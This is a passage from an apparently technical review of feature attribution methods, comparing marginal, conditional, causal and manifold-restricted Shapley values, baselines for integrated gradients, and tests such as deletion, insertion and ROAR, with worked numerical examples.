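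Approximations can also change what the attributions mean. An older version of TreeSHAP estimates conditional averages from the number of training cases in each branch of a tree. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* classes it as a conditional method but notes that it gives no credit to features the trees do not use, because the trees contain no information about them. This version of TreeSHAP would therefore give the insulin prescription zero credit in a tree model that ignores it, as the marginal value function would. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, a second network learned to predict each kind of Shapley value. Its top feature matched that of a slower calculation in about 80 per cent of cases for marginal values and 63 per cent for conditional ones.

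Even with perfect knowledge of the data, somebody has to decide which features to list. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* shows algebraically that listing a copy of one feature can change another feature's credit. For example, suppose f multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average 0 and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Knowing one of them leaves the expected output at 0 and knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets ½. If we add a feature C that always equals B, knowing A together with either B or C is enough to raise the expected output to 1. A's credit rises to ⅔ and B and C get ⅙ each, so A now looks four times as important as B even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

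Miroshnikov and colleagues avoid both difficulties by putting dependent features into groups and giving each group one attribution. If the groups are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional value functions agree. In the model with three features, x₂ and x₃ together get 5 however strongly they correlate, as long as x₁ is independent of both. In the redlining example, district and ethnicity together get −1.5 under either value function. Grouping works well when the user doesn't need to separate the members of a group. But an auditor investigating redlining needs to know which of the two features the lender's model uses, and she can't learn that from their combined attribution.

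### Adding knowledge of causes

A third option takes the causal relations in the world into account instead of ignoring them or treating every correlation alike. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

as their value function. Janzing and colleagues write the same expression, but for them "do" means typing numbers into the model, which leaves the other inputs alone. For Heskes and colleagues it means changing the features in the world, so the effects of those features change too.

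Their main example is a bike rental model that uses temperature and ignores the season. The season affects the temperature, which affects rentals. Suppose the yearly average is 12 degrees and the model predicts 10 more rentals for each degree above it. If a winter day and an autumn day are both 13 degrees, the model predicts 10 rentals above average for each. But the normal temperature is 4 degrees for the winter day and 15 for the autumn day.

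| Value function | Winter day: season, temperature | Autumn day: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, +10 | 0, +10 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | −40, +50 | +15, −5 |
| Causal, season always first | −80, +90 | +30, −20 |

The marginal attributions are the same on both days. Heskes and colleagues object that people would explain the days differently, because 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. They also point out that the marginal value function measures only direct effects and so leaves out root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features.

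The conditional value function gives the same numbers as the middle row here, but it would give those numbers even if the causal direction were reversed. Suppose a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores temperature. Heating the air doesn't change the season, so the causal value function gives temperature no credit, while the conditional one still gives it some.

The bottom row uses asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. These values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends them for measuring the importance of genes. Heskes and colleagues warn that adding a causal link can change these values even if the link has zero strength. In their example, a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features, x₁ and x₂, is 1. When the output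 is 1, each feature normally gets ¼. If somebody declares that x₁ comes before x₂, without adding any actual effect, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets ½.

All of this requires a causal diagram, which most datasets don't have. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates causal effects from the data and weights attributions by them. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that observations alone are generally not enough to determine what causes what, so a diagram learned from data rests on assumptions the user has to check.

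Martin and Haufe also show that being true to the data differs from being true to the world. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after breakfast. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast doesn't affect who has it. If the reading is 129 after an average breakfast of 60 grams, the probability of diabetes is still 15 per cent. With the same reading after only 10 grams, it is over 99 per cent, because so little food can't account for the reading, and after 110 grams it is close to zero.

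A good model has to use breakfast in this way to interpret the glucose reading. For the patient who ate 10 grams, the Shapley values computed from the data give glucose and breakfast about +0.42 each, so a reader could conclude that a light breakfast causes diabetes. The marginal value function doesn't avoid this problem, because the model uses breakfast. Martin and Haufe's own method treats the other features as if someone had set their values. If a doctor fixed the patient's glucose artificially, breakfast would provide no information about diabetes, so its credit is zero.

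That removes the misleading number but gives up completeness. The prediction is about 0.85 above average, but glucose keeps its +0.42 and breakfast gets nothing, so about half the difference is unexplained. This may be acceptable to a scientist looking for causes of diabetes, but a doctor who wants to know why this patient's prediction is so high needs to know about the breakfast.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a feature's effect inside a model does reveal a cause in the world. They consider the average change in the output when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. This is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if the following conditions hold:

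- The model has learned the probabilities in the data exactly, and the data reflect all the causal links.
- The data contain every relevant variable.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

Glucose violates the last condition because diabetes raises it. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales but omits the weather violates the condition about relevant variables. When the conditions hold, a scientist can learn about direct causes by studying the model's own behaviour, an approach Chen and colleagues recommend for loan decisions rather than for science. Their division between the two purposes is therefore a useful default with exceptions.

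The marginal value function is popular largely because it needs neither a causal diagram nor conditional distributions. However, it may evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence. Rozenfeld regards such inputs as a practical weakness that engineers can partly remedy, whereas *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* argues that explanations relying on them are inherently misleading.

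## Whether explanations may use inputs that could not occur

A fifteen-year-old licensed driver can appear in an explanation because the marginal value function takes the age from one person and the licence from another. Suppose a health model uses height, weight and body mass index (BMI, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). The software explains the risk for a person who is 1.95 m tall and weighs 90 kg, using a background row for a person who is 1.55 m tall and weighs 50 kg. Their BMIs are 23.7 and 20.8, both healthy.

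To calculate Shapley values with this row, the software runs the model on all eight inputs that take each feature from one person or the other. Two are the original people. In the other six, the BMI doesn't match the height and weight. For example, one has a height of 1.95 m, a weight of 50 kg and a BMI of 23.7, although a person of that height and weight would have a BMI of 13.1.

These six are off-manifold inputs, meaning they are unlike any that the data could produce. The manifold is the surface on which real data lie. Since height and weight determine BMI, real people's entries lie on a curved surface in the three-dimensional space of possible entries. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case. If d hidden factors determine n features, apart from a little noise, the data satisfy n − d equations, and splices of two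 cases usually break them. In the paper's example, the software keeps some pixels of a handwritten digit and takes the rest from other digits, which gives a jumble of strokes that nobody would write.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that integrated gradients has the same problem, even though it doesn't splice inputs. The straight path from baseline to input can leave the data even when both ends are real. Halfway between a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1 is an image with both digits overlaid in grey. Halfway between the two people is an ordinary person of 1.75 m and 70 kg, except that the recorded BMI is 22.2 when it should be 22.9. So the path can stay close to the data when the inputs are rows in a table, but pass through very strange images when they are pictures.

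### Wrong, misleading and unreadable explanations

Frye and colleagues call Shapley values off-manifold if they come from the marginal value function and on-manifold if they come from the conditional one. Neural networks are often unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, so Frye and colleagues argue that an explanation based on splices averages over outputs that mean little. They make three criticisms of such explanations and test each one.

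To test whether off-manifold explanations can be wrong, the researchers needed data with a known correct explanation, so they generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the cases, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An outlier-detection program called an isolation forest separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions. A quarter of the off-manifold explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, and two thirds failed at the highest. On-manifold explanations failed far less often.

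Splicing inputs together causes these failures. Suppose an outlier has zeros for its first five features and ones for the other fifteen. The software keeps features 6 to 10 and fills in the rest from an ordinary case. If that case is all ones, the result is also all ones, so it is ordinary. If that case is all zeros, the result has five ones among fifteen zeros and looks like an outlier. Features 6 to 10 can get credit for an anomaly that the splicing created.

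A supporter of the marginal value function could answer that the program would react if features 6 to 10 were inconsistent with the rest, so giving them credit describes the program correctly. But somebody who asks why the program flagged this case wants to know which readings are out of line, and the on-manifold explanation shows this better. However, it had an advantage here because the researchers knew the exact distribution, which they would have to estimate with real data.

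Frye and colleagues used US census records of about 49,000 people to argue that off-manifold explanations can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute. They trained a network on 13 features to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further so that changing the entry for sex had little effect on its output. The two versions were equally accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. For the second version, the average off-manifold attribution to sex across the data was zero. The on-manifold attributions were similar for both versions, and Frye and colleagues conclude that the second still depends on sex in a way that the off-manifold explanation conceals.

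The 98.5 per cent doesn't establish this. The second network may have learned to infer sex from other entries, such as marital status. Or it may have stopped using sex altogether, which would change few predictions if the first network had used it only slightly. The on-manifold attributions can't distinguish between the two, because the conditional value function assigns credit even to features that a model doesn't use. Comparing each network's predictions for men and women would test more directly whether the bias had survived.

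Explanations that depend on unrealistic inputs can be made to misrepresent a model. This concern doesn't depend on the experiment above, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives theoretical support for it.

To support the claim that off-manifold explanations become unreadable when there are many features, Frye and colleagues explained a digit classifier's predictions for randomly chosen digits. The on-manifold maps clearly show the pen strokes and a few important blank areas. The off-manifold maps are fainter and spread over the whole region, although their attributions add up to the same total. They also measured when in the calculation a pixel makes a difference. With splices, a pixel mostly matters once a large share of the other pixels is in place, because the input is a jumble before that. On the manifold, far fewer pixels are enough.

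Frye and colleagues judged readability by eye and didn't test it on users. The digit maps from networks with random weights showed that a clear outline doesn't prove an explanation is good. Participants in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found explanations clearest when they drew every absent feature separately, which relies on even more impossible combinations than ordinary splicing. Impossible inputs may therefore make explanations harder to read for images but not for tables.

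### Filling the gaps with a learned model

Frye and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the conditional value function when exact matches are too rare to count. The first is a generative model, which invents realistic values for the absent features:

1. Train an encoder that summarises a complete case in a few hidden numbers, together with a decoder that turns such numbers back into a complete case.
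2. Train another encoder to guess the hidden numbers from an incomplete case, in which a value that never occurs in the data, such as −1, marks the absent features.
3. To find v(S), give this second encoder the features in S, draw several sets of hidden numbers from its guess and decode them into complete cases. Then run the original model on these cases and average the outputs.

For example, if only the top half of a 9 is visible, the generative model might complete it as a 9 in some draws and as an 8 in others.

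Their other method learns the value function directly. A network g sees only the features in S and tries to predict what the original model f outputs for the complete case. Its training minimises

E[(f(x) − g(x_S))²]

over random cases and random sets S. Many complete cases can share the same visible features, so g can't predict the output exactly. The guess with the smallest mean squared error is the average output over all those cases, which is the conditional value function.

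A generative model can work for every classifier trained on the same data, whereas g works for only one. However, g needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same precision. It was also more accurate on all four datasets, measured by the mean squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S).

| Data | Splicing | Generative model | Learned value function |
|---|---|---|---|
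| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

None of these errors could reach zero, because part of an input doesn't determine the output for the whole. The drug-use data have only ten yes-or-no features, so the researchers could find enough matching people to calculate the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. The generative model closed about half of the gap between splicing's error and this minimum, and the learned value function closed 97 per cent. The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so the comparison measures how well each method estimates that average, not whether an explanation should use it.

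### The case for impossible inputs

Supporters of the marginal value function can reply that a model has an output for every input it accepts, and that engineers also need to understand its behaviour on strange inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that marginal attributions can show whether a model uses weight or BMI, which helps with finding faults. Such faults can matter when a nurse mistypes a height or a hospital starts to treat patients unlike those in its records.

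Splicing is a crude way to look for these faults, though. It combines columns from random rows, so it doesn't concentrate on likely typing errors or on the patients a hospital expects. It also averages the model's outputs for unrealistic combinations with its outputs for ordinary ones. An engineer who wants to know how the model responds to a mistyped height can enter one directly.

Inputs that could not occur can have a large effect on the average. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management because marginal ones can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. The attributions of 50½ and −50 for the model 101x₁ − 100x₂ are an extreme example.

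A conditional explanation, however, usually depends on a second model to fill in missing inputs, and that model's mistakes become part of the explanation. Suppose the lender's customers have an average income of 5 and average debts of 2, and higher incomes go with higher debts. Customers with debts of 3 have an average income of 6, and customers with an income of 4 have average debts of 1.5. A badly trained fill-in model might assume an income of 8, instead of 6, for customers with debts of 3.

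| | Correct fill-in | Faulty fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| v with no features | 11 | 11 |
| v with only income | 9 | 9 |
| v with only debts | 12 | 18 |
| v with both | 6 | 6 |
| Attribution to income | −4 | −7 |
| Attribution to debts | −1 | +2 |

The rejected applicant's debts now appear to count in her favour, although the lender's formula hasn't changed. Both pairs of attributions add up to −5, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal the mistake. The marginal value function gives −3 and −2 without any estimate of how income and debts are related.

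Chen and colleagues consider conditional estimates generally biased. The error is also hard to measure, because the true averages are known only for simple artificial data, and a generative model has to be right for an exponential number of feature combinations. They still consider Frye and colleagues' two methods the most promising available.

Even a perfect estimate may not be what an engineer wants. Frye and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the best possible predictions, its on-manifold attributions come to describe how the features relate to the outcome in the data. They checked this on the drug-use data by training a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 combinations of features and measuring how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the on-manifold attributions of a single forest trained on all ten features. Frye and colleagues regard describing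 the data in this way as an advantage, but it doesn't help an engineer find a fault in a particular forest.

### How much the choice of estimator matters

The need for a second model would be a minor inconvenience if different estimators gave nearly the same conditional values. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, using artificial data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true values. They trained each estimator on 1,000 cases and explained 250 others.

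No estimator was the most accurate in every test. Fitting a separate linear regression to each combination of features was the most accurate method for a linear model with correlated features, but it did poorly when the researchers added two products of features to the model. Estimators that assume normally distributed data were the most accurate in most tests with correlated features, but the data in these tests were normally distributed.

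Processor time varied even more. In one experiment, the separate linear regressions took half a second, while a version of the learned value function proposed by Frye and colleagues took almost 14 hours. Nearly all of that was training, after which the network explained all 250 cases in about two seconds.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, extended the comparison with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets that can make predictions for a new table without further training. The true Shapley values are unknown on real data, so they used essentially the same error measure as Frye and colleagues. In simulations, this measure had correlated strongly with the error in the attributions. The table compares some of their results for seven measurements of abalone, whose average correlation is 0.89,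 and eleven measurements of wine, whose average correlation is 0.20.

| Estimator | Abalone | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing, which ignores correlations | 8.679 | 0.145 |
| Linear regression for each combination | 1.684 | 0.146 |
| Random forest for each combination | 1.239 | 0.071 |
| Generative model (variational autoencoder) | 1.182 | 0.093 |
| TabPFN for each combination | 1.137 | 0.145 |
| TabPFN once, with absent features marked as missing | 6.501 | 0.245 |

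The two TabPFN rows come from the same version of the software. On the abalone data, TabPFN's error rose almost sixfold when the researchers gave it the whole table with absent features marked as missing, instead of only the present features. They suspect that its training data rarely included completely empty columns. A user could easily choose the faulty setup, since TabPFN accepts missing values and returns plausible numbers for them.

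TabPFN was among the best estimators for abalone, but for wine it did no better than splicing, while random forests halved the error. The wine model is a random forest, and Olsen and Christensen recommend an estimator that resembles the model being explained. Most of the estimators in the table come much closer to the conditional average than splicing does when features are as strongly correlated as the abalone measurements, but a poorly chosen estimator can do no better than splicing, or do worse, when correlations are weak.

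### Keeping only the realistic splices

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise. They accept the argument of Janzing and colleagues that an explanation should set features rather than observe them, but they don't want it to depend on outputs for unrealistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, makes splices and then discards the unrealistic ones. In the simplest case, where changing one input leaves the others alone, it works as follows:

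1. Choose a region Z of realistic inputs. This can be the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9 per cent of the data, or whatever a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic inputs accepts.
2. For each set S, keep the explained input's values for the features in S and fill in the others from random rows.
3. Discard every splice outside Z and average the model's outputs over the rest. This average is v(S).
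4. Put these values into the usual Shapley formula.

In symbols, the value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

and the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output for realistic inputs. The method still needs a second model to recognise the region, but that model only has to decide whether an input is realistic. It doesn't have to invent values for the absent features.

The researchers tested ManifoldShap with two features that have a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. They counted how often the ignored feature received the larger attribution in 500 cases. This never happened with unrestricted interventional values, but it happened in 4 per cent of cases with ManifoldShap and in more than 30 per cent with conditional values. They then changed the model's outputs only outside the region. After this change, the second feature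 received the larger attribution in more than half of the cases with unrestricted interventional values and in about 10 per cent with ManifoldShap. In theory, changes outside the region shouldn't affect ManifoldShap, so errors in recognising the region may explain part of that 10 per cent.

Further tests used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and crime figures for US communities. The classifiers relied only on race for realistic inputs but behaved differently for unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant feature first. The unrestricted interventional values and the conditional values both ranked irrelevant features first more often than they ranked race first. These tests measure what ManifoldShap was designed to do, so they are good evidence that it resists changes in a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs, but weaker evidence that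 people should prefer it for ordinary models.

An earlier compromise by Yeh and colleagues (2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs have little influence. Taufiq and colleagues object that the attributions then explain the product instead of the model. With two independent standard normal features, the density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2). If the model is exp(x₁²/2), the product depends only on x₂, so x₁ gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses.

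ManifoldShap also lacks some of the marginal value function's guarantees. Suppose two binary features are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree in 90 per cent of cases. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the input is (1, 1). The mismatched pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5 per cent of the data, and the attributions depend on whether the chosen region includes them.

| Value function | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
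|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ManifoldShap, mismatched pairs included | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, mismatched pairs excluded | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the narrower region, ManifoldShap gives the ignored feature even more credit than the conditional value function does. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees zero credit for ignored features only if the region has a suitable shape, and that it becomes less accurate about what causes the model's output when realistic inputs are sparse. The user has to choose how wide to make the region. A wider one brings the attributions closer to ordinary interventional ones but lets in more of the unusual inputs the method was supposed to exclude.

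The definition also requires the explained input to lie within the region. A bank may therefore get no explanation of why its model flagged a very unusual payment unless it widens the region, even though unusual payments are the ones it most needs to understand.

### Other paths for integrated gradients

Discarding individual points doesn't work for integrated gradients, because completeness depends on an unbroken path from the baseline to the input. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) cites two methods that change the path instead. Manifold Integrated Gradients and Geodesic Integrated Gradients replace the straight line with a shortest path under a geometry learned from the data or derived from the model. Between a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1, such a path might pass through progressively narrower zeros instead of images of the two digits superimposed.

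The paper's own method uses a generative model to determine the path. These models are trained to turn samples from a simple reference distribution, such as random noise, into realistic data through a series of small changes. Many transformations could do this, so the paper selects one using optimal transport, the mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. The classifier's gradients then serve only to divide the change in its output along that path among the input features.

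The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee that the path stays on the true manifold. If the path starts from noise, its first points can't look like real data. The objection to learned fill-ins also applies to this method, since two generative models trained on the same photographs may produce different paths and so different attributions for the same classifier.

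## Whether tests can show which baseline is better

Choosing between two baselines by looking at their attribution maps is easy, but it assumes that the network recognises objects the way people do. A map that outlines a goldfinch seems better than one that highlights the leaves behind it, but the network may rely on the leaves. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes an experiment in which a similar assumption fails.

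The experiment uses handwritten digits with a patch added in the top left corner. The patch's brightness encodes the digit, rising in equal steps from black for a 0 to white for a 9. A network trained on these pictures classified over 99 per cent of them correctly. The article then compares two maps. An edge detector, which is a simple filter that marks outlines without using the network, produces a map that shows the digit clearly. Expected gradients, with training images as baselines, highlights the corner instead. The researchers removed the patch from the test pictures and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so the edge detector's map is wrong, although most viewers would probably have preferred it.

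### Removing pixels to test an attribution

Researchers therefore look for tests that use the network instead of a viewer's judgment. Two of the most popular for images are deletion and insertion. A deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time, and record the network's score for the original class after each step.
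3. Continue until none of the original picture is left, then measure the area under the curve of scores.

In the deletion test, if the attribution ranks the important pixels first, the score falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

Both tests need a value to replace each removed pixel, and that value is a baseline. In a linear model, this makes the test completely circular. Replacing feature i with a value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, and this drop equals the feature's attribution when r is the baseline. The area under the output curve is smallest when the largest drops come first, so no ranking can beat the one from attributions that use the test's own replacement values as the baseline.

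Suppose a detector returns 2p + 5q, where p and q are the brightness of two pixels. In one picture p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, so the output is 3.3. In the average picture p is 0.5 and q is 0.1.

| Replacement | Attributions with this baseline (p, q) | Outputs if p goes first | Outputs if q goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8, 1.5 | 1.5, then 0 | 1.8, then 0 |
| Average picture | 0.8, 1.0 | 2.5, then 1.5 | 2.3, then 1.5 |

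Lower outputs are better, so removing p first scores better if the replacement is black, and removing q first scores better if it is the average picture. A researcher who used deletion to compare the two baselines would find that each scores better when it is also the replacement. This is why the marginal ranking scored better in the loan experiment of Chen and colleagues.

Deep networks aren't linear, but they show signs of the same problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. The researchers replaced pixels with either average values or a blurred copy of the picture. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The researchers asked whether uniform noise would do better still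 if the test replaced pixels with noise, but they didn't run that experiment.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Every method used 500 samples, which puts baselines drawn from a distribution at a disadvantage. Neighbouring pixels also reveal much of what a removed pixel looked like. To deal with this, the researchers removed a whole box around the centre of each map's attributions. All the baselines then performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random numbers, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph.

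Some tests measure the size of an effect as well as its rank. Sarpong and Commey describe one called infidelity:

E[(Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, and φᵢ is the claimed effect of feature i per unit of change. The formula compares the predicted change in the output with the actual one. Someone has to choose how to draw I, and the best attribution depends on that choice. In the linear detector, the weights 2 and 5 predict every change perfectly, so the plain gradient, which has no baseline, does best on this test. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the method that ranks highest on one test often ranks last on another.

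### The search for a neutral replacement

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the replacement matters in deep networks. They tried 11 replacements, including black, the average colour of the dataset, several kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. For ResNet50, they computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could make a preferred method look good by choosing a replacement that suited it. Deletion was just as unreliable for a vision transformer, which they tested with nine replacements.

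Insertion gave more stable rankings for ResNet50 and slightly unstable ones for the transformer. But Picard and colleagues don't consider the stable rankings trustworthy. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the replacement, which is usually unlike anything in the training data. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from such unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to real ones. Insertion may therefore give the highest score to whichever attribution makes the image look familiar soonest, whatever the replacement.

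Blücher and colleagues tried to make the ranking of attribution methods independent of the replacement by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. When Picard and colleagues repeated this with 12 attribution methods and ten replacements, the ranking still depended on the replacement.

They also prove that the problem exists in linear models. If the replacement is zero, the best deletion order depends on each feature's weight times its value. This favours integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, the gradient multiplied by the input, and two methods that hide parts of the picture. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best order depends on the weights alone. Picard and colleagues conclude that noise favours the plain gradient, but this part of the proof has the order backwards. The noise raises a feature by ½ on average, so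 in the two-pixel detector it adds 1 to the output through p and 2.5 through q. The outputs are lowest if p is removed first (4.3, then 6.8), but the gradient ranks q first (5.8, then 6.8). Their main point still holds, because the two replacements favour different orders.

The researchers then ask what a good replacement would be like. They start with two properties:

- It should remove information. They measure this by how far the network's logits fall as the replacement spreads over the picture.
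- It should keep the picture close to the training data. They measure the distance to the nearest training example, using the network's internal representation of both.

None of the replacements they tested had both properties. The ones that removed the most information also produced the most unfamiliar images.

They add three requirements. The first is that an image made up only of the replacement should not favour any class, but ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most of the replacements they checked. This fits the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found.

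The second requirement is that the replacement should not depend on the picture, which rules out filling the gap with a generative model. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, a generative model will probably paint in more snow, so the evidence remains. In another example, removing two very different sets of pixels, one of them entirely random, led to nearly the same reconstructed picture, so both sets would get similar deletion scores.

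The third requirement is that the replacement should depend on the network, since networks differ in what they treat as empty. Picard and colleagues construct such an image for each network:

1. Describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position.
2. Fix the strengths at their average over the dataset, which makes the result look more like a natural image.
3. Adjust the positions until the values that enter the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible.

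If those values reach zero, only the constants in the last layer contribute to the logits. This also addresses the problem of balanced evidence, at least for ResNet50, because the values entering its last layer can't be negative and so can't cancel out. A photograph of a cat and a dog would activate features of both animals, so it wouldn't count as empty.

The new replacement balanced removing information and staying close to the data better than the others did. However, Picard and colleagues designed it to do this, and they don't show that it ranks attributions more accurately. The replacement images for nine networks also looked very different from one another. Adopting this replacement would probably not remove the circularity, because a deletion test that used it would tend to favour attributions that used the same image as their baseline.

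### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues object to deletion tests for another reason. When a network's score falls, it may have lost useful information, or it may simply be reacting badly to a strange picture. Their alternative is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the attributions to rank the features in every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones, for example the top 10 per cent.
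3. Train a new network on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the result with that of a network trained after removing the same number of features at random.

If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, that counts in favour of the attribution. The new network is trained on data containing the replacement values, so it can learn to ignore them. This makes the choice of replacement less important, but the positions of the removed pixels can still carry information about the class. If an attribution method picks out exactly the ink of a handwritten 3, the replaced pixels form the shape of a 3, which the new network can learn to recognise.

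More seriously, ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a dataset with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An attribution that gives all the credit to that feature is correct. But a model retrained without that feature can use the second one and do nearly as well, so the attribution scores poorly on ROAR.

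ROAR can also favour one value function over another. Suppose we add a coin toss, x₃, to the example of Janzing and colleagues, in which x₂ always equals x₁ and the model returns x₁. The task is to predict x₁. Marginal attributions give x₂ and x₃ zero credit, while conditional attributions divide the credit between x₁ and x₂.

| Features removed | Ranking that could lead to this | Accuracy after retraining |
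|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Either | 100% |
| x₁ and x₃ | Marginal | 100% |
| x₁ and x₂ | Conditional, or marginal if the tie falls that way | 50% |

When the test removes two features, conditional attributions always lead to the larger fall in accuracy, although marginal attributions describe the model exactly. ROAR is therefore a reasonable test for finding where the data contain useful information, but it can mislead an engineer looking for faults in a particular model.

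In practice, the differences in scores may also be too small to matter. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applied ROAR to five attribution methods on census and credit card records, replacing removed features with their average values. The area under the accuracy curve ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 for the census records and from 0.374 to 0.383 for the credit card records. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. The scores may also be close because both datasets contain overlapping features, which would let the retrained networks recover much of the accuracy they lost.

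### Comparing trained and random networks

Adebayo and colleagues' test compares a trained network's attributions with those of randomised networks, without removing anything from the picture. If the attributions stay the same, they probably reflect the picture more than the network. A second version compares the original network with one trained on shuffled labels.

Sarpong and Commey consider passing these two tests necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and they list integrated gradients as passing both. But Sundararajan and Taly found with MNIST digits that the result can depend on the baseline and on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

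The test is also too easy for some baselines to pass. If the software draws a new image of random noise as the baseline each time, the map changes even when the network doesn't. Such a baseline would look sensitive to the network's weights because of changes in the noise.

A correct attribution can also fail a test that compares the maps of trained and untrained networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with another altered version of MNIST, in which the intensity of noise scattered across each image encodes the digit. A trained network reached over 99 per cent accuracy, but its expected-gradients map looked just like the one for a network with random weights. The researchers designed the data to produce this result, and few real datasets are like that. Still, nobody knows in advance how different the maps of a trained and an untrained network should look.

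### Networks with a known mechanism

These tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how the network worked. Many benchmarks use artificial data to get around this problem, but knowing how the data were made doesn't establish what the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct attribution. It varies the shapes' colour, size and position to make it plausible that the network relies on the shapes, but this remains an assumption. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier benchmarks for tabular data, several of which define the correct answer independently of the model.

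*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network has one simple behaviour, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another. The correct answers still depend on a baseline. For most of the networks, they are found by setting a feature to zero and recording how much the output changes, because zero is "typically considered a neutral choice". For the two-pixel detector, this would make 1.8 and 1.5 the correct attributions. Integrated gradients with the average picture as the baseline gives 0.8 and 1.0, so it would have a mean squared error of 0.625, even though it perfectly divides up the difference in output from the average picture.

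An example from Lee and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They argue that a heart rate of 0 should get credit when a model predicts heart disease, since it means the heart has stopped. But their formula for the correct attribution sets the feature to 0, which changes nothing if it is already 0. The formula therefore gives an attribution of zero, and a method that gave the heart rate any credit would score lower. Zero also isn't a valid input for networks that compute logical formulas, because their inputs are −1 or 1. Lee and colleagues use a different comparison for simple "and" and "or" networks, and provide no correct answers for other formulas because they find it hard to define a baseline for them.

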